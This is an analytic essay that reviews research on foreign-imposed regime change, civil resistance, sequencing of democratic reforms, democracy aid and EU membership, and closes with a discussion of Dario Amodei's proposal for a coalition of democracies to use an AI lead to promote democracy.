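*Forced to Be Free?* (Downes and Monten 2013) examined 70 imposed regime changes from the twentieth century. On average, the target states gained little democracy compared with similar states where no change was imposed, and they were no more likely to become consolidated democracies. Democratic interveners did no better than autocratic ones, and the United States did no better than other democracies, according to Downes and Monten's summary for policymakers, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* (Belfer Center).

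Removing only the leader has the worst record. A ruler who owes his position to a foreign power usually has few supporters at home, so he has little reason to risk a free election. The shah of Iran and Augusto Pinochet of Chile ruled as dictators after US-backed coups in 1953 and 1973. Carlos Castillo Armas, whom the United States helped into power in Guatemala in 1954, was assassinated three years later.

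Interveners do better if they also build institutions, for instance by sponsoring elections, but only where conditions already favor democracy. Downes and Monten name three such conditions: a developed economy, a fairly homogeneous society and earlier experience of representative government. Restoring a democracy also tends to work. France, Belgium and the Netherlands got their elected governments back after the Allied victory in 1945, but they had been democracies until Germany occupied them, so their recovery doesn't show whether outsiders can create a democracy where there was none.

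A democracy that intervenes abroad may not want to install another democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2006) argue in *Intervention and Democracy* that a democratic leader stays in office by satisfying a large part of the public, who will judge an intervention by what their country gains, such as a military base, cheaper oil or an ally against an enemy. An autocrat in the target state is well placed to supply these because he depends on only a few people and can pay them for their loyalty.

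Suppose an intervener wants a naval base in Norvania that most Norvanians oppose. A dictator who depends on 1,000 officers and officials can keep them content with $20,000 each, so the base costs the intervener $20 million in aid. An elected president needs 2 million votes. If each of those voters would accept the base in return for $100 of better public services, the base costs $200 million. The base therefore costs less under the dictator, and he won't be voted out in favor of a candidate who promises to close it.

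Bueno de Mesquita and Downs studied interventions by democracies, autocracies and the United Nations in wars and other disputes since 1946, and found little improvement in democracy afterward and often a decline. Their theory fits Iran and Guatemala well, but it cannot explain every failure. In *Article Review 26*, a review of Downes and Monten's article, Peceny (2014) points out that Downes and Monten's data include a variety of democracies that did try to build democratic institutions. Such attempts usually failed too where conditions were poor.

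### Civil war

The political scientist Dan Reiter and his colleague Goran Peic studied when civil wars began between 1920 and 2004. Reiter (2011) reports in *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* that civil war becomes eight times as likely if a foreign power defeats a state in war and then replaces its government. Reiter and Peic argue that such a war wrecks the state's ability to govern. Fighting damages roads and power stations, the victor dismisses experienced officials, and the army that might have put down a rebellion no longer exists.

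Peic and Reiter found in *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004* that an imposed change hardly ever causes a civil war unless it comes with a war between states and alters institutions as well as the leadership. They could not confirm that occupation troops increase the risk. Reiter still argues in his 2011 article that few things are more likely to make people support an insurgency than foreign soldiers in their country, which is plausible but goes beyond his statistical results.

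In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), a study of 120 cases between 1816 and 2008, Downes also finds that imposed regime change makes civil war more likely. According to a note on the book from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, changes that replace only the leader are particularly likely to end badly, whereas Peic and Reiter see the most danger where the intervener also changes the institutions. Downes's data start about a century earlier, which may account for some of the difference. An intervener who has already won a war cannot tell from these two studies whether it would be safer to leave the old institutions alone.

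Downes argues that regime change imposed by outsiders can go wrong for two reasons. The first is that a defeated army often breaks up instead of surrendering, and its soldiers scatter into the countryside and become the core of an insurgency. The second is that the new leader has to satisfy both the foreign government that supports him and the people he rules, and a concession to either one angers the other.

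Downes and O'Rourke, in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela* (2025), report that nearly half of the leaders whom outsiders bring to power later lose it by force. Laurent Kabila, for example, took power in Zaire in 1997 after Rwanda and Uganda invaded. Many Congolese resented the Rwandan officers around him, so in July 1998 he ordered foreign troops to leave. Within days Rwanda and Uganda were backing a new rebellion against him, which began the second Congo war. Kabila's bodyguard killed him in 2001. Downes argues in *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change and the Survival of Leaders*, a chapter of his book, that the risk of losing power by force is greatest for leaders who arrive without new institutions to support them.

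More than 40 percent of states that go through an imposed regime change have a civil war within ten years, according to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, an excerpt from a 2011 essay by Downes. This is a raw frequency, so it does not show how many of these wars would have happened anyway. The figure also includes violence that was part of the takeover. After Romania overthrew Hungary's communist government in 1919, for instance, the new ruler, Miklós Horthy, began a "White Terror" that killed about 5,000 people.

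### Peace between former enemies

The finding that most favors supporters of regime change concerns war between states. In *Ensuring Peace*, Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008) examined every period of peace that followed a cease-fire in an interstate war between 1914 and 2001. Peace lasted longer if the victor had replaced the loser's government. The effect faded over time if the new government was a puppet, but not if it was a democracy. By comparison, the strength of the cease-fire agreement made almost no difference.

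Downes, however, finds that regime change does not make conflict between the intervener and its target less likely. The two results are compatible because the studies cover different cases. Lo and colleagues include only states that had just fought a war, and compare wars that ended with a new government to wars that did not. Many of Downes's cases did not follow a war. Regime change may therefore make another war less likely only when the intervener has just defeated the target in a war.

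### Covert attempts

Few attempts at regime change are open invasions. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), Lindsey O'Rourke used US archives to list every American attempt to change a foreign government during the Cold War, and counted 64 covert attempts and six overt ones. The covert attempts included coups, assassination plots, aid to rebels and secret help for candidates in elections.

Of the 64 covert attempts, 25 (about 39 percent) replaced the leader. Ryan Grauer notes in *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021) that the attempts were most likely to succeed against weak states that were both democracies and US allies. Such governments posed little threat to the United States.

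Even successful operations brought few lasting benefits. Over the next ten years, the new governments were no less likely to have a militarized dispute with the United States than states it had not targeted. Governments that survived an attempt were considerably more likely to have such a dispute. Civil war and mass killing also became more likely in the target states, especially after failed attempts. Most of the operations did not stay secret, according to the publisher's summary of O'Rourke's book.

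Aid to foreign dissidents toppled the government in only about 10 percent of cases. That figure partly reflects how difficult some of the targets were, so the odds may differ elsewhere. In the early Cold War, for example, the United States supported resistance groups in communist Albania and Soviet Ukraine, where the police state was at its strongest. The US-backed coups in Iran and Guatemala did remove those countries' governments, but in Guatemala a 36-year civil war followed that killed an estimated 200,000 people.

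Downes and O'Rourke wrote in 2025 that the United States had never removed a foreign leader by airpower alone, and that its threats of force had worked only against nearly defenseless states. In January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and about two months later the United States and Israel bombed Iran while President Trump urged Iranians to take control of their country, as Fortune (2026) reported. Both operations reportedly used AI, but they are too recent for studies that follow a country for five or ten years.

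### Do interveners choose hard cases?

Great powers usually impose new governments on relatively weak states, as the political scientist Melissa Willard-Foster explains in the Belfer Center's *Q&A with Melissa Willard-Foster*. Weak states are easier to defeat, but they are also less likely to become stable democracies whatever outsiders do. Simply comparing these states with others will therefore make the intervention look responsible for problems that existed before it.

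Suppose that half of all autocracies are poor, and that without intervention 10 percent of poor autocracies and 30 percent of rich ones would become democracies within a decade. Then 20 percent of all autocracies would democratize. If 90 percent of the countries targeted for intervention are poor, only 12 percent of them would democratize, even if intervention has no effect. A researcher who compared the two figures would wrongly conclude that intervention had prevented some countries from becoming democracies.

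Downes and Monten dealt with the selection problem by matching, or comparing each target with states that were similar in wealth, diversity and other respects but had no imposed change. In a model with all 6,618 observations, interveners who tried to build democratic institutions had a strong positive effect on democracy. Among the matched cases, the effect was significant only at the looser 10 percent level. These interveners had apparently tended to choose countries with better prospects, so the selection problem can make intervention look either better or worse than it is.

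The other studies use different comparisons, and each leaves a different gap.

| Study | What it compares | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Downes and Monten | Imposed regime changes with similar states that had none | Differences that nobody measured, such as a government already close to collapse |
| Peic and Reiter | States after an imposed change with other states, adjusting for other causes of civil war | Defeated states may be so unusual that few others resemble them |
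| Lo and colleagues | Wars that ended in an imposed change with wars that ended in other ways | Imposing a government usually takes a decisive victory, which may keep the peace by itself |
| O'Rourke | Targets of US operations with states the United States left alone | The United States chose governments with which it already had serious disagreements |

Peceny mainly criticizes Downes and Monten's choice of cases. Their full list of 107 regime changes since 1816 includes only those in which outsiders removed the leader. It leaves out foreign interventions to settle civil wars, such as the one that led to the Dayton peace agreement in Bosnia, although several countries became consolidated democracies after UN peacekeeping missions. It also leaves out US pressure on friendly autocrats. During El Salvador's civil war in the 1980s, the United States pushed the government it supported toward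 freer elections, and Peceny thinks this helped make the country more democratic.

Including these cases would probably improve the record of outside intervention. But Peceny says a wider list should also include failures, such as the US-backed rebels who lost in Angola, and he suspects the overall result would still be close to zero. The criticism matters most to anyone considering pressure that stops short of removing a government, because the best data exclude such pressure almost by definition.

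### Why West Germany and Japan were different

Supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq often pointed to West Germany and Japan, which became stable democracies after the Allies occupied them in 1945. Both had industrial economies, little ethnic or linguistic diversity, and some experience of elected government. Germany had gained that experience under the Weimar Republic, and Japan in the 1920s, when party leaders headed most cabinets and all adult men gained the vote.

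Germany and Japan probably turned out differently from Iraq because more of their administration survived. Japan's emperor ordered his forces to surrender, they obeyed, and the occupiers governed through the existing ministries. Germany's central government disappeared, but the army surrendered and the Western Allies rebuilt public life from the town councils up, starting with local elections in 1946. Fear of the Soviet Union also gave people in both countries a reason to put up with American troops. Physical destruction cannot explain the difference, because bombing had ruined far more of Germany and Japan than of Iraq.

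Iraq's army had fallen apart before the US administrator, Paul Bremer, formally disbanded it, according to Responsible Statecraft's *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash* (2021), a review of Downes's book. Bremer's order made matters worse. The occupiers also dismissed members of the ruling Baath Party from public jobs, which disrupted supplies of electricity and clean water. Reiter thinks this fueled the insurgency. Fighting between Sunni and Shia Iraqis then made it much harder for politicians to share power.

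Iraq held competitive elections in 2005, but Downes and Monten noted in 2012 that Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties worldwide, scored it as barely more democratic than before the invasion. By then the war had killed about 4,500 US soldiers and, by conservative estimates, more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. In *The Trouble With Regime Change*, Haass (2026) accepts that the United States permanently ended Saddam Hussein's regime but judges that the result did not come close to justifying the losses.

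Libya fits Downes and Monten's conditions less clearly. NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, and Libyans voted in a largely free national election the next year. Downes and Monten describe Libya as weak and poor, but oil had given it one of the highest average incomes in Africa, and nearly all Libyans are Sunni Muslims. By those measures, it had better prospects than Iraq. But Gaddafi had kept the army and the ministries weak so nobody could use them against him, and no foreign force stayed to disarm the militias that had defeated him. By 2014 the country had two rival governments and a second civil war.

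Four cases are too few for a firm conclusion, especially since Germany and Japan were great powers that had lost a total war. But Libya suggests that wealth and a shared religion are not much help without a working state. The first question about a country's prospects is probably whether its officials, police and soldiers would still turn up to work after the government fell.

### Change from within

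Civil resistance has a much better record than foreign force. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. About 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Five years after a campaign succeeded, the chance that the country was a democracy was 57 percent if the campaign had been nonviolent and less than 6 percent if it had been violent.

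Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation is that far more people will join a strike or a march than an armed group. Soldiers and officials become less willing to obey orders to stop large crowds, which include their relatives and neighbors. When enough of them refuse, the ruler falls but the army and the civil service remain. Foreign invasions often destroy these institutions.

These figures also have a selection problem. People may be more likely to protest peacefully where the government is already weak or fairly tolerant, and such countries may have been more likely to become democracies anyway. The 57 percent figure also covers only successful campaigns, so it is not the chance that a country will become a democracy if its citizens begin to protest.

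Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. In 2020 Chenoweth reported that 65 percent had succeeded in the 1990s but less than 34 percent since 2010. One reason is that the average campaign's peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010. Newer movements also relied more on street demonstrations and less on strikes and other forms of non-cooperation, and governments had become better at dividing and discrediting them. Only about 8 percent of armed campaigns succeeded.

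Foreign support can help such movements, but not reliably. In a 2021 report, Chenoweth and Stephan found that training activists before mass protests began was the most consistently useful kind of help. Direct funding had no consistent effect, and movements suffered if foreign governments were also supporting armed groups in the same country. Similarly, Downes and O'Rourke thought that an alliance with a foreign military could discredit Venezuela's popular opposition and provoke a nationalist backlash.

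Outsiders also have trouble predicting when an autocracy will open up. In *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined all democratizations since 1800 and concluded that in more than two-thirds of them, rulers trying to prevent democracy made mistakes that weakened their hold on power. Pinochet, for example, held a referendum in 1988 on extending his rule and lost it. If most transitions begin this way, a foreign government may do better to prepare for an autocrat's mistake than to try to force a transition on its own schedule.

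### Does outside pressure make a transition stall?

Military intervention by democracies often produces an incomplete transition to democracy. Gleditsch, Christiansen and Hegre (2007), in *Democratic Jihad?*, studied interventions between 1960 and 1996 and found that the targets seemed to become more democratic in the short term but tended to end up as unstable semi-democracies. PRIO's *Democratic Intervention?* describes the same result in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya. Civil war is most common in semi-democracies.

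This does not really conflict with Downes and Monten, who found little democratic gain on average. Gleditsch and colleagues studied military interventions by democracies, whether or not they removed the leader, while many of Downes and Monten's cases only replaced one strongman with another. The risk of a stalled transition is therefore greatest when the intervener tries to democratize the country. An intervener who only wants a friendly dictator is more likely to get an autocracy, whether stable or unstable.

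An intervention can stall because elections are much quicker to organize than the institutions that make it safe to accept the results. Iraq and Libya both voted within two years of their rulers' fall, well before either had a police force that could protect the losers. A leader who depends on foreign support also has reason to stop democratizing partway, because he needs elections to satisfy his sponsor but could lose a fully free one. His rivals can use nationalism against him by calling him a puppet, which gives him a reason to become more nationalist himself.

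Nobody seems to have tested directly whether imposed transitions stall more often than homegrown ones in similar countries. Many homegrown transitions stall too. Over two-fifths of countries were not democracies five years after a successful nonviolent campaign. Interveners tend to choose poor and divided states, whose transitions might have stalled anyway. Force plausibly adds to the risk in such states, because it often destroys the institutions that a complete transition needs. Separate evidence on peaceful pressure, such as democracy aid or conditions for joining an alliance, is more encouraging.

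Regimes whose democratization stalled after an invasion have mostly had wars at home. In 2011 Reiter thought that neither Iraq nor Afghanistan, despite their many problems, would attack a neighbor anytime soon. Both countries' armies had broken up after the invasions, which is probably part of the reason. A state that starts to democratize under pressure short of war would keep its army. That makes a collapse like Iraq's less likely, but if the transition stalled, nationalist politicians would still have the means to fight abroad.

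## Can the dangerous stage be avoided?

Some countries pass through the dangerous stage quickly and peacefully, but nobody has found a reliable way for outsiders to bring this about. Most attempts to open up an autocracy do not result in democracy. Mansfield and Snyder recommend sequencing, which means building courts, administration and other institutions before holding fully competitive elections. But the rulers who would have to build these institutions usually have good reasons not to. The evidence is better for more modest steps, such as disarming fighters before the first election after a civil war.

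### How often do transitions stall?

V-Dem's dataset of regime changes gives the best count. Only 32 percent of its 680 episodes produced a transition in either direction, but 201 of them could not have produced one, so the figure for autocracies that liberalized is more useful. *Episodes of regime transformation*, by Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, counts 371 episodes of liberalization in autocracies between 1900 and 2019 with a known outcome.

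| What happened after an autocracy began to liberalize | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It became a democracy | 145 | 39% |
| It reversed course | 123 | 33% |
| It settled down as an autocracy with flawed elections | 87 | 23% |
| It met the minimum conditions for democracy but reverted before a founding election | 16 | 4% |

An episode counts only if a country gains at least 0.10 on V-Dem's 0-to-1 electoral index. This excludes reforms that stall sooner, so an autocrat's first small concessions lead to democracy less than 39 percent of the time. But a country can try again. Norvania would probably count as one failure, because its 1951 reforms stalled for a decade, and one success, because it became a democracy in 1961. Argentina's record includes four failed attempts as well as the transitions that began in 1912 and in the early 1980s.

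Successful transitions differ greatly in length. Spain held a competitive election less than two years after its dictator, Francisco Franco, died in 1975. Mexico's ruling party began to open elections in 1977 and did not lose the presidency until 2000.

The way an attempt fails also matters. Since 1946, 13 percent of the liberalizations that fell short of democracy have had a successful coup. More than three-quarters of those coups came in liberalizations that reversed course, and none came in those that settled into a stable autocracy with elections. Maerz and colleagues suggest that coups are less likely when the elite manages liberalization as a way to stay in power. Many stalled transitions may therefore have stopped about where the ruler wanted.

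Successful transitions to democracy seem to involve fewer conflicts between states than failed ones, but about as many civil conflicts. Almost 9 percent of the failed liberalizations since 1946 involved a conflict between states, compared with 4 percent of the successful ones. For civil conflict, the figures are 27 and 26 percent. The difference in conflicts between states fits Mansfield and Snyder's theory, but the figures are unadjusted, and war may have caused some of the failures. The civil conflict figures suggest that even a country that becomes a democracy can have a civil conflict on the way.

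### Should institutions come first?

Mansfield and Snyder argue that nationalist politicians thrive where courts, parties and the press are weak, so a country that strengthens these before opening up elections should be safer. One of their examples is Britain, which had a legislature, a free press and the rule of law before most men could vote. Another is South Africa, where the white minority had built working institutions for itself under apartheid. Their cautionary example is Burundi, where foreign donors pressed a dictatorship of the Tutsi minority into holding elections in 1993. Within months, more than 100,000 people had died in ethnic killings.

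The examples are more complicated than this suggests. Britain's gradual opening did not keep it out of the Crimean War, which Mansfield and Snyder themselves use to illustrate the dangers of democratization. Political violence killed roughly 14,000 people in South Africa between 1990 and 1994. In Burundi, the mass killing began after Tutsi soldiers murdered the newly elected Hutu president, Melchior Ndadaye. Civilians did not control the army, so better courts or newspapers would not have protected him.

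Mansfield and Snyder do not want to suppress democratization for the sake of peace, and they think some countries need not wait long. They expect institutions to develop quickly where people are fairly rich and literate, or where institutions from an earlier democracy can be revived, as in much of South America. The hard cases are poor or ethnically divided countries, and those where oil revenue frees the government from depending on taxpayers.

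Thomas Carothers, an expert on democracy assistance at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *How Democracies Emerge* (2007) that sequencing relies on autocrats to make reforms that threaten them. An independent judge can rule against the president, and a civil service with its own authority can refuse his orders. An autocrat who wants economic growth can often get it without giving up much control, so growth is a weak incentive for legal reform. Carothers thinks putting institutions first will probably mean that democracy never comes.

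His alternative is gradualism, which means introducing political competition in small steps instead of postponing it. A closed autocracy might allow independent media and local elections, while a country that already holds flawed national elections might make them more competitive. He agrees that a state needs basic administrative capacity and a monopoly of force before it democratizes, but not that it needs efficient and impartial institutions. He also thinks poverty, ethnic division and undemocratic neighbors make democracy harder but don't prove that a country is unready for it.

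Mansfield and Snyder (2007), in *Exchange*, replied that democratizing in the wrong order can also block democracy in the long run, because early elections may mobilize illiberal groups that are then hard to dislodge. In *The Debate on "Sequencing"*, Carothers argued that they had missed his main point, the conflict between autocracy and the institutions they wanted it to build. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama added that state-building has often been violent, so it is an awkward first stage for a policy meant to prevent violence.

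History partly supports both sides. Berman (2007) points out in *How Democracy Was Born* that very few of today's stable democracies followed the orderly path people associate with England. France declared a republic with universal suffrage in the 1790s and ended the decade under a military ruler. It tried again in 1848, and its elected president, Louis-Napoleon, seized power three years later. But each attempt had effects that outlasted it. The king who returned in 1814 had to accept a constitution, a two-chamber parliament and equality before the law. A failed transition can therefore make a later one easier.

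Berman's account weakens the case for sequencing as a policy, because so few countries have managed it. But it offers little reassurance about the dangers of democratizing, since the first French republic fought much of Europe and Louis-Napoleon repeatedly took France to war after becoming Napoleon III. Most of her examples also eventually became democracies, so they can't show how often early failures don't lead to democracy.

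The best statistical evidence on the order of reforms concerns economic growth, not war. In *State-building prior to democratisation does not enhance economic development*, Gjerløw, Knutsen and colleagues studied more than 180 countries from 1789 to 2019. They found that countries which built strong states before democratizing did not grow faster in the long run. They also argue that few autocrats build capable states, and that those who do are very reluctant to give up power.

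Mansfield and Snyder are probably right that a country with working institutions has a safer transition. Fjelde and colleagues support this for civil war, at least, finding that clean elections reduce the risk only alongside a capable parliament or independent courts. But Carothers is more convincing in doubting that waiting will produce such institutions. If most democratizations begin with an autocrat's mistake, as Treisman found, few autocrats will follow a plan that ends with them losing power.

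The two sides differ less in practice than the debate suggests. In their 2007 chapter, Mansfield and Snyder recommend combining reforms of the state with limited forms of political participation, which is close to gradualism. The remaining dispute is over how long a country should put off a national election that the government could lose.

### The Arab Spring

The Arab uprisings that began in late 2010 tested both sides' arguments. In 2007 Mansfield and Snyder had warned that a sudden democratic opening in the Islamic world might make war more likely, because the press was inflammatory, the rule of law was weak and many borders did not match national identities. They wrote about the region again in *Democratization and the Arab Spring* (2012). Over the next few years, several of the countries had civil wars or coups, but none of the new elected governments started a war with another state.

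Egypt came closest to what the theory predicts. Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood won a free presidential election in 2012, and the army removed him a year later. In June 2013 Egyptian politicians met Morsi to discuss a dam that Ethiopia was building on the Nile. Some proposed sabotage and support for Ethiopian rebels, not realizing that the meeting was on live television. This looks like nationalist outbidding, but no war followed. Morsi also kept the peace treaty with Israel and helped negotiate a cease-fire in Gaza in November 2012.

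Tunisia did better for a while. After two political assassinations in 2013, the main trade union federation and three other civic groups brokered a deal between Islamists and their opponents. The country adopted a new constitution in 2014 and held free elections that year. Its new democracy did not consolidate, and in 2021 President Kais Saied suspended parliament and began to rule by decree.

Tunisia also complicates the argument for reform from above. In 2007 Mansfield and Snyder cited it, along with Jordan, Morocco and Qatar, as a modest success for careful reform that began with the state and the economy. Yet Tunisia became a democracy only after protesters drove out its president, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, in January 2011. Jordan, Morocco and Qatar have avoided civil war, but their monarchs still hold the real power.

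In Libya, analysts disagreed about when to hold the first election. Some wanted to disarm the militias before the vote of July 2012. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, published the opposite view that year, that a long delay would only expose the weakness of the unelected interim government and help its rivals. Militias in cities such as Misrata were already running their own territory, so Libya lacked the monopoly of force that even Carothers requires. According to a later account from the institute, many people thought the vote had been rushed, and Libya's leaders and the countries that had intervened were eager to show a success. The war of 2014 suggests that the election came too early, but an unelected government might have lost control even sooner.

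### Elections after a civil war

In *Time to Kill* (2011), the political scientist Dawn Brancati and Snyder tested a narrower form of sequencing, in which the delay lasts months or years instead of decades. They examined elections after civil wars between 1945 and 2008, and matched similar cases because the conditions that lead to an early election may also make another war more likely. They found that holding the first national election later significantly reduced the risk of a new war. Whether local or national elections came first made no significant difference.

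Brancati and Snyder argue that an early election after a war is dangerous because the strongest organizations at that point are the ones that fought it. Their leaders may reject a defeat at the polls and go back to fighting, or win and govern so unfairly that others rebel. An early election is less dangerous if one side has won decisively, if the fighters have disarmed, or if peacekeepers are present. A stronger bureaucracy and less corruption also help. Sharing power reassures the likely losers, but Brancati and Snyder warn that it can keep the wartime leaders in office and cause trouble later.

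*Sequencing the Peace*, a study by Joshi, Melander and Quinn of peace agreements between 1989 and 2012, similarly found that the first election could strengthen peace if the two sides had already accommodated each other through measures such as an amnesty, the release of prisoners and a transitional government that included both sides. Without such measures, peace was much more likely to break down after the vote. All of these measures are much quicker than building an independent judiciary, so this kind of sequencing is more realistic than the kind Carothers criticized.

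Bosnia and Liberia show the difference preparation can make. Bosnia voted in September 1996, nine months after its peace agreement. Flavio Cotti, the official responsible for approving the election, had warned that a premature vote would give extreme nationalists democratic legitimacy. A 1998 assessment, reprinted in the Kofi Annan Foundation's *Elections and Peacebuilding* (2017), concludes that it did. War did not resume, but tens of thousands of NATO troops were there to prevent it.

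Liberia waited two years after its 2003 peace agreement to hold an election. In that time, UN peacekeepers disarmed about 100,000 people, and rebel leaders held posts in a transitional government under the agreement. No governing party or former rebel army dominated the 2005 election, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf won the presidency peacefully.

Outsiders often make the timing worse by pressing for early elections. Brancati and Snyder note in *Rushing to the Polls* that foreign mediators have done this since the Cold War, although they sometimes also supply the peacekeepers who make such elections safer. A good first election does not end the danger, since Cederman and colleagues found that the risk of ethnic civil war is also higher after the second competitive election.

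### Democracy aid

Democracy aid pays for things like training judges, running elections and supporting civic groups. Savun and Tirone argue in *Foreign Aid, Democratization, and Civil Conflict* (2011) that this aid helps rival groups trust promises made during a transition. For example, Western donors gave Ghana's electoral commission about $12 million before the 1996 election, which made it harder for the losers to claim that the government had rigged the vote.

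One study tested whether democracy aid reduces the risk of civil conflict in democratizing countries. It covered countries eligible for aid between 1990 and 2003, with 1,600 observations, each for one country in one year. A country counted as democratizing if its Polity score had risen by at least three points in two years. Without democracy aid, democratizing made the odds of a new civil conflict about 4.4 times as high. Each extra dollar of aid per 1,000 people cut those odds by about 4 percent, and democratizing countries that received at least a moderate amount had about the same risk as countries that were not democratizing.

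This result looks too good to be true. In the basic model, about $35 of aid a year per 1,000 people would cancel the added risk. For a country of 10 million people, that is only $350,000 a year, which is hardly enough to reform a court system. The effect of aid is also significant only at the 10 percent level. More likely, donors tended to choose countries whose transitions were already going well.

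Savun and Tirone tried to deal with this problem by using changes in aid that had little to do with the recipient's prospects. They used the size of the donors' economies and changes in how closely each country voted with the United States at the UN to predict how much aid it would get. Aid still reduced the risk, but by a more believable amount. Here, $35 per 1,000 people lowers a democratizing country's yearly risk of conflict by about 0.4 percentage points.

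Jessica Braithwaite and Amanda Licht reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Effect of Civil Society Organizations and Democratization Aid on Civil War* (2020). They studied low- and middle-income countries between 1969 and 2011 and found that democracy aid made civil war more likely. According to Peace Science Digest's *The Status of Civil Society Influences Whether Democracy Aid Spurs Civil War*, the risk at the maximum level of aid was 11.5 times as high as with no aid in countries with the weakest civic groups, and about six times as high in countries with the strongest. Braithwaite and Licht think groups with no hope of peaceful reform may use the money and training to organize a rebellion.

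These multiples compare extremes that few countries experience, and donors may send more aid where they expect trouble. The two studies also address different questions, since Savun and Tirone's basic model showed a benefit only for countries already democratizing. Together they suggest that aid is safer when a government has already started to reform than when donors use it to force reform. The supply of aid has also become less certain since the US government dismantled its main aid agency, USAID, in 2025.

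### The promise of membership

Unlike aid, international organizations can impose a lasting penalty for going back on reform. Edward Mansfield and Jon Pevehouse argued in 2006 that leaders of democratizing states join such organizations partly to make their promises believable. Using data for 1965 to 2000, they found that democratization makes states more likely to join. This shows that new democracies want the commitment, but it does not show whether the commitment keeps them democratic or at peace.

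The European Union is the strongest example, because membership is valuable and the EU requires applicants to be stable democracies that protect minorities. In 1997 the EU declined to open membership talks with Slovakia because its prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, governed in an authoritarian way. His opponents took power after the 1998 election, and Slovakia joined in 2004.

The prospect of membership also gave politicians a reason to settle nationalist disputes. Ethnic Hungarians and Romanians had fought in the streets of the Romanian city of Târgu Mureș in 1990, and nationalists in both countries could exploit the conflict. In 1996 the two governments signed a treaty that confirmed their border and protected minorities, largely because both wanted to join the EU and NATO. This is a clear case of outsiders changing the incentives that worry Mansfield and Snyder.

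But the countries that joined the EU in 2004 were fairly rich and well educated, and many of them might have become stable democracies anyway. The offer of membership also has to be believable. Turkey made democratic reforms between 2002 and 2005, but Maerz and colleagues note that human rights abuses grew worse once the EU insisted that reforms be implemented. They date Turkey's move toward autocracy from 2007. Several European governments openly opposed Turkish membership, so Turkish leaders had reason to doubt that further reform would be rewarded.

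The EU also loses much of its influence once a country has joined. Hungary joined in 2004 and became much less democratic under Viktor Orbán after 2010. A promise of future membership also does not protect a country while it waits. NATO told Georgia and Ukraine in April 2008 that they would one day become members, and Russia invaded Georgia that August.

### What the remedies require

| Remedy | Time | Cooperation needed | Outside guarantor |
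|---|---|---|---|
| Building institutions before competitive elections | Often decades, less where earlier institutions survive | A ruler willing to accept limits on his own power | Not essential |
| Preparing for the first election after a civil war | Months to a few years | The former enemies | Usually peacekeepers |
| Democracy aid | Several years of funding | A government already committed to reform | Helpful for elections, through observers |
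| Membership of an organization like the EU | About a decade for Poland, which applied in 1994 and joined in 2004 | A government that wants to join | Essential, and it must be willing to admit the country |

All these remedies depend on people inside the country who want them to work. A ruler who thinks foreign governments are trying to overthrow him is unlikely to let them train his judges and has no reason to seek membership in their organizations. Pressure strong enough to start a transition may therefore rule out most of the help that would make the transition safer, at least until the ruler is gone.

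Outsiders can help prepare for a transition before a dictatorship falls. Portugal's Socialist Party was founded in West Germany in 1973, with help from the German Social Democrats, while Portugal was still a dictatorship. Army officers overthrew the regime a year later, and the Socialists won the first free election in 1975. The European Community offered Portugal aid on condition that it stay on a democratic path, and admitted it in 1986.

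## Who proposes to use an AI lead to democratize autocracies?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the clearest proposal to use an AI lead to spread democracy. Two well-known works often read alongside his have different aims. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes promising China not to interfere in its internal affairs. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes a democratic revolution in China as a forecast rather than a proposal. None of these writers gives more than a sentence or two to the years just after an autocracy begins to open up, when Mansfield and Snyder expect the greatest danger of war.

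### The stick and the carrot

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei describes the good that "powerful AI" might do. He uses the term for systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies. He thinks the technology naturally lends itself to improving health and reducing poverty, but he sees no strong reason to expect it to favor democracy. Autocrats could use it for surveillance and propaganda, so supporters of democracy would have to fight for a better outcome.

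He proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear lead in AI, even if only temporarily. Its members would secure their supply chain, expand quickly and keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from their adversaries. The coalition would apply pressure through military superiority, and it would offer more and more countries a share in the benefits of AI in return for their support in promoting democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the program through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until accepting the offer served them better than competing with a stronger opponent.

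The offer would require those adversaries to stop competing with the democracies, but Amodei does not say they would have to hold elections. Norvania could apparently accept the offer and keep its dictator.

Amodei expects change inside autocracies to come more gradually and by other means. Healthier and better-educated people should be more inclined to support democracy. Democratic governments could also provide information and AI services that autocracies cannot block or monitor. Amodei imagines everyone carrying a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and has written about how to break a dictator's hold on the public.

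He is cautious, calling the historical link between economic development and democracy very loose and recalling that US policymakers wrongly expected trade to liberalize China. But his doubts are about whether autocracies will become democracies, not about what might go wrong on the way. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Yugoslavia's wars also began that year. Serbia after Milošević is a more encouraging example because it did not start another war, although assassins killed its reformist prime minister, Zoran Đinđić, in 2003.

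Amodei also suggests that AI could help courts reach more impartial decisions, citizens find common ground and governments deliver services. Weak institutions are central to Mansfield and Snyder's theory, so strengthening them quickly with AI could in principle make a transition safer. But Amodei is writing about improving existing democracies, and he does not discuss offering this help to a country whose regime is losing power. An autocrat would also have the same reason to resist an impartial AI system in his courts as to resist an independent judge.

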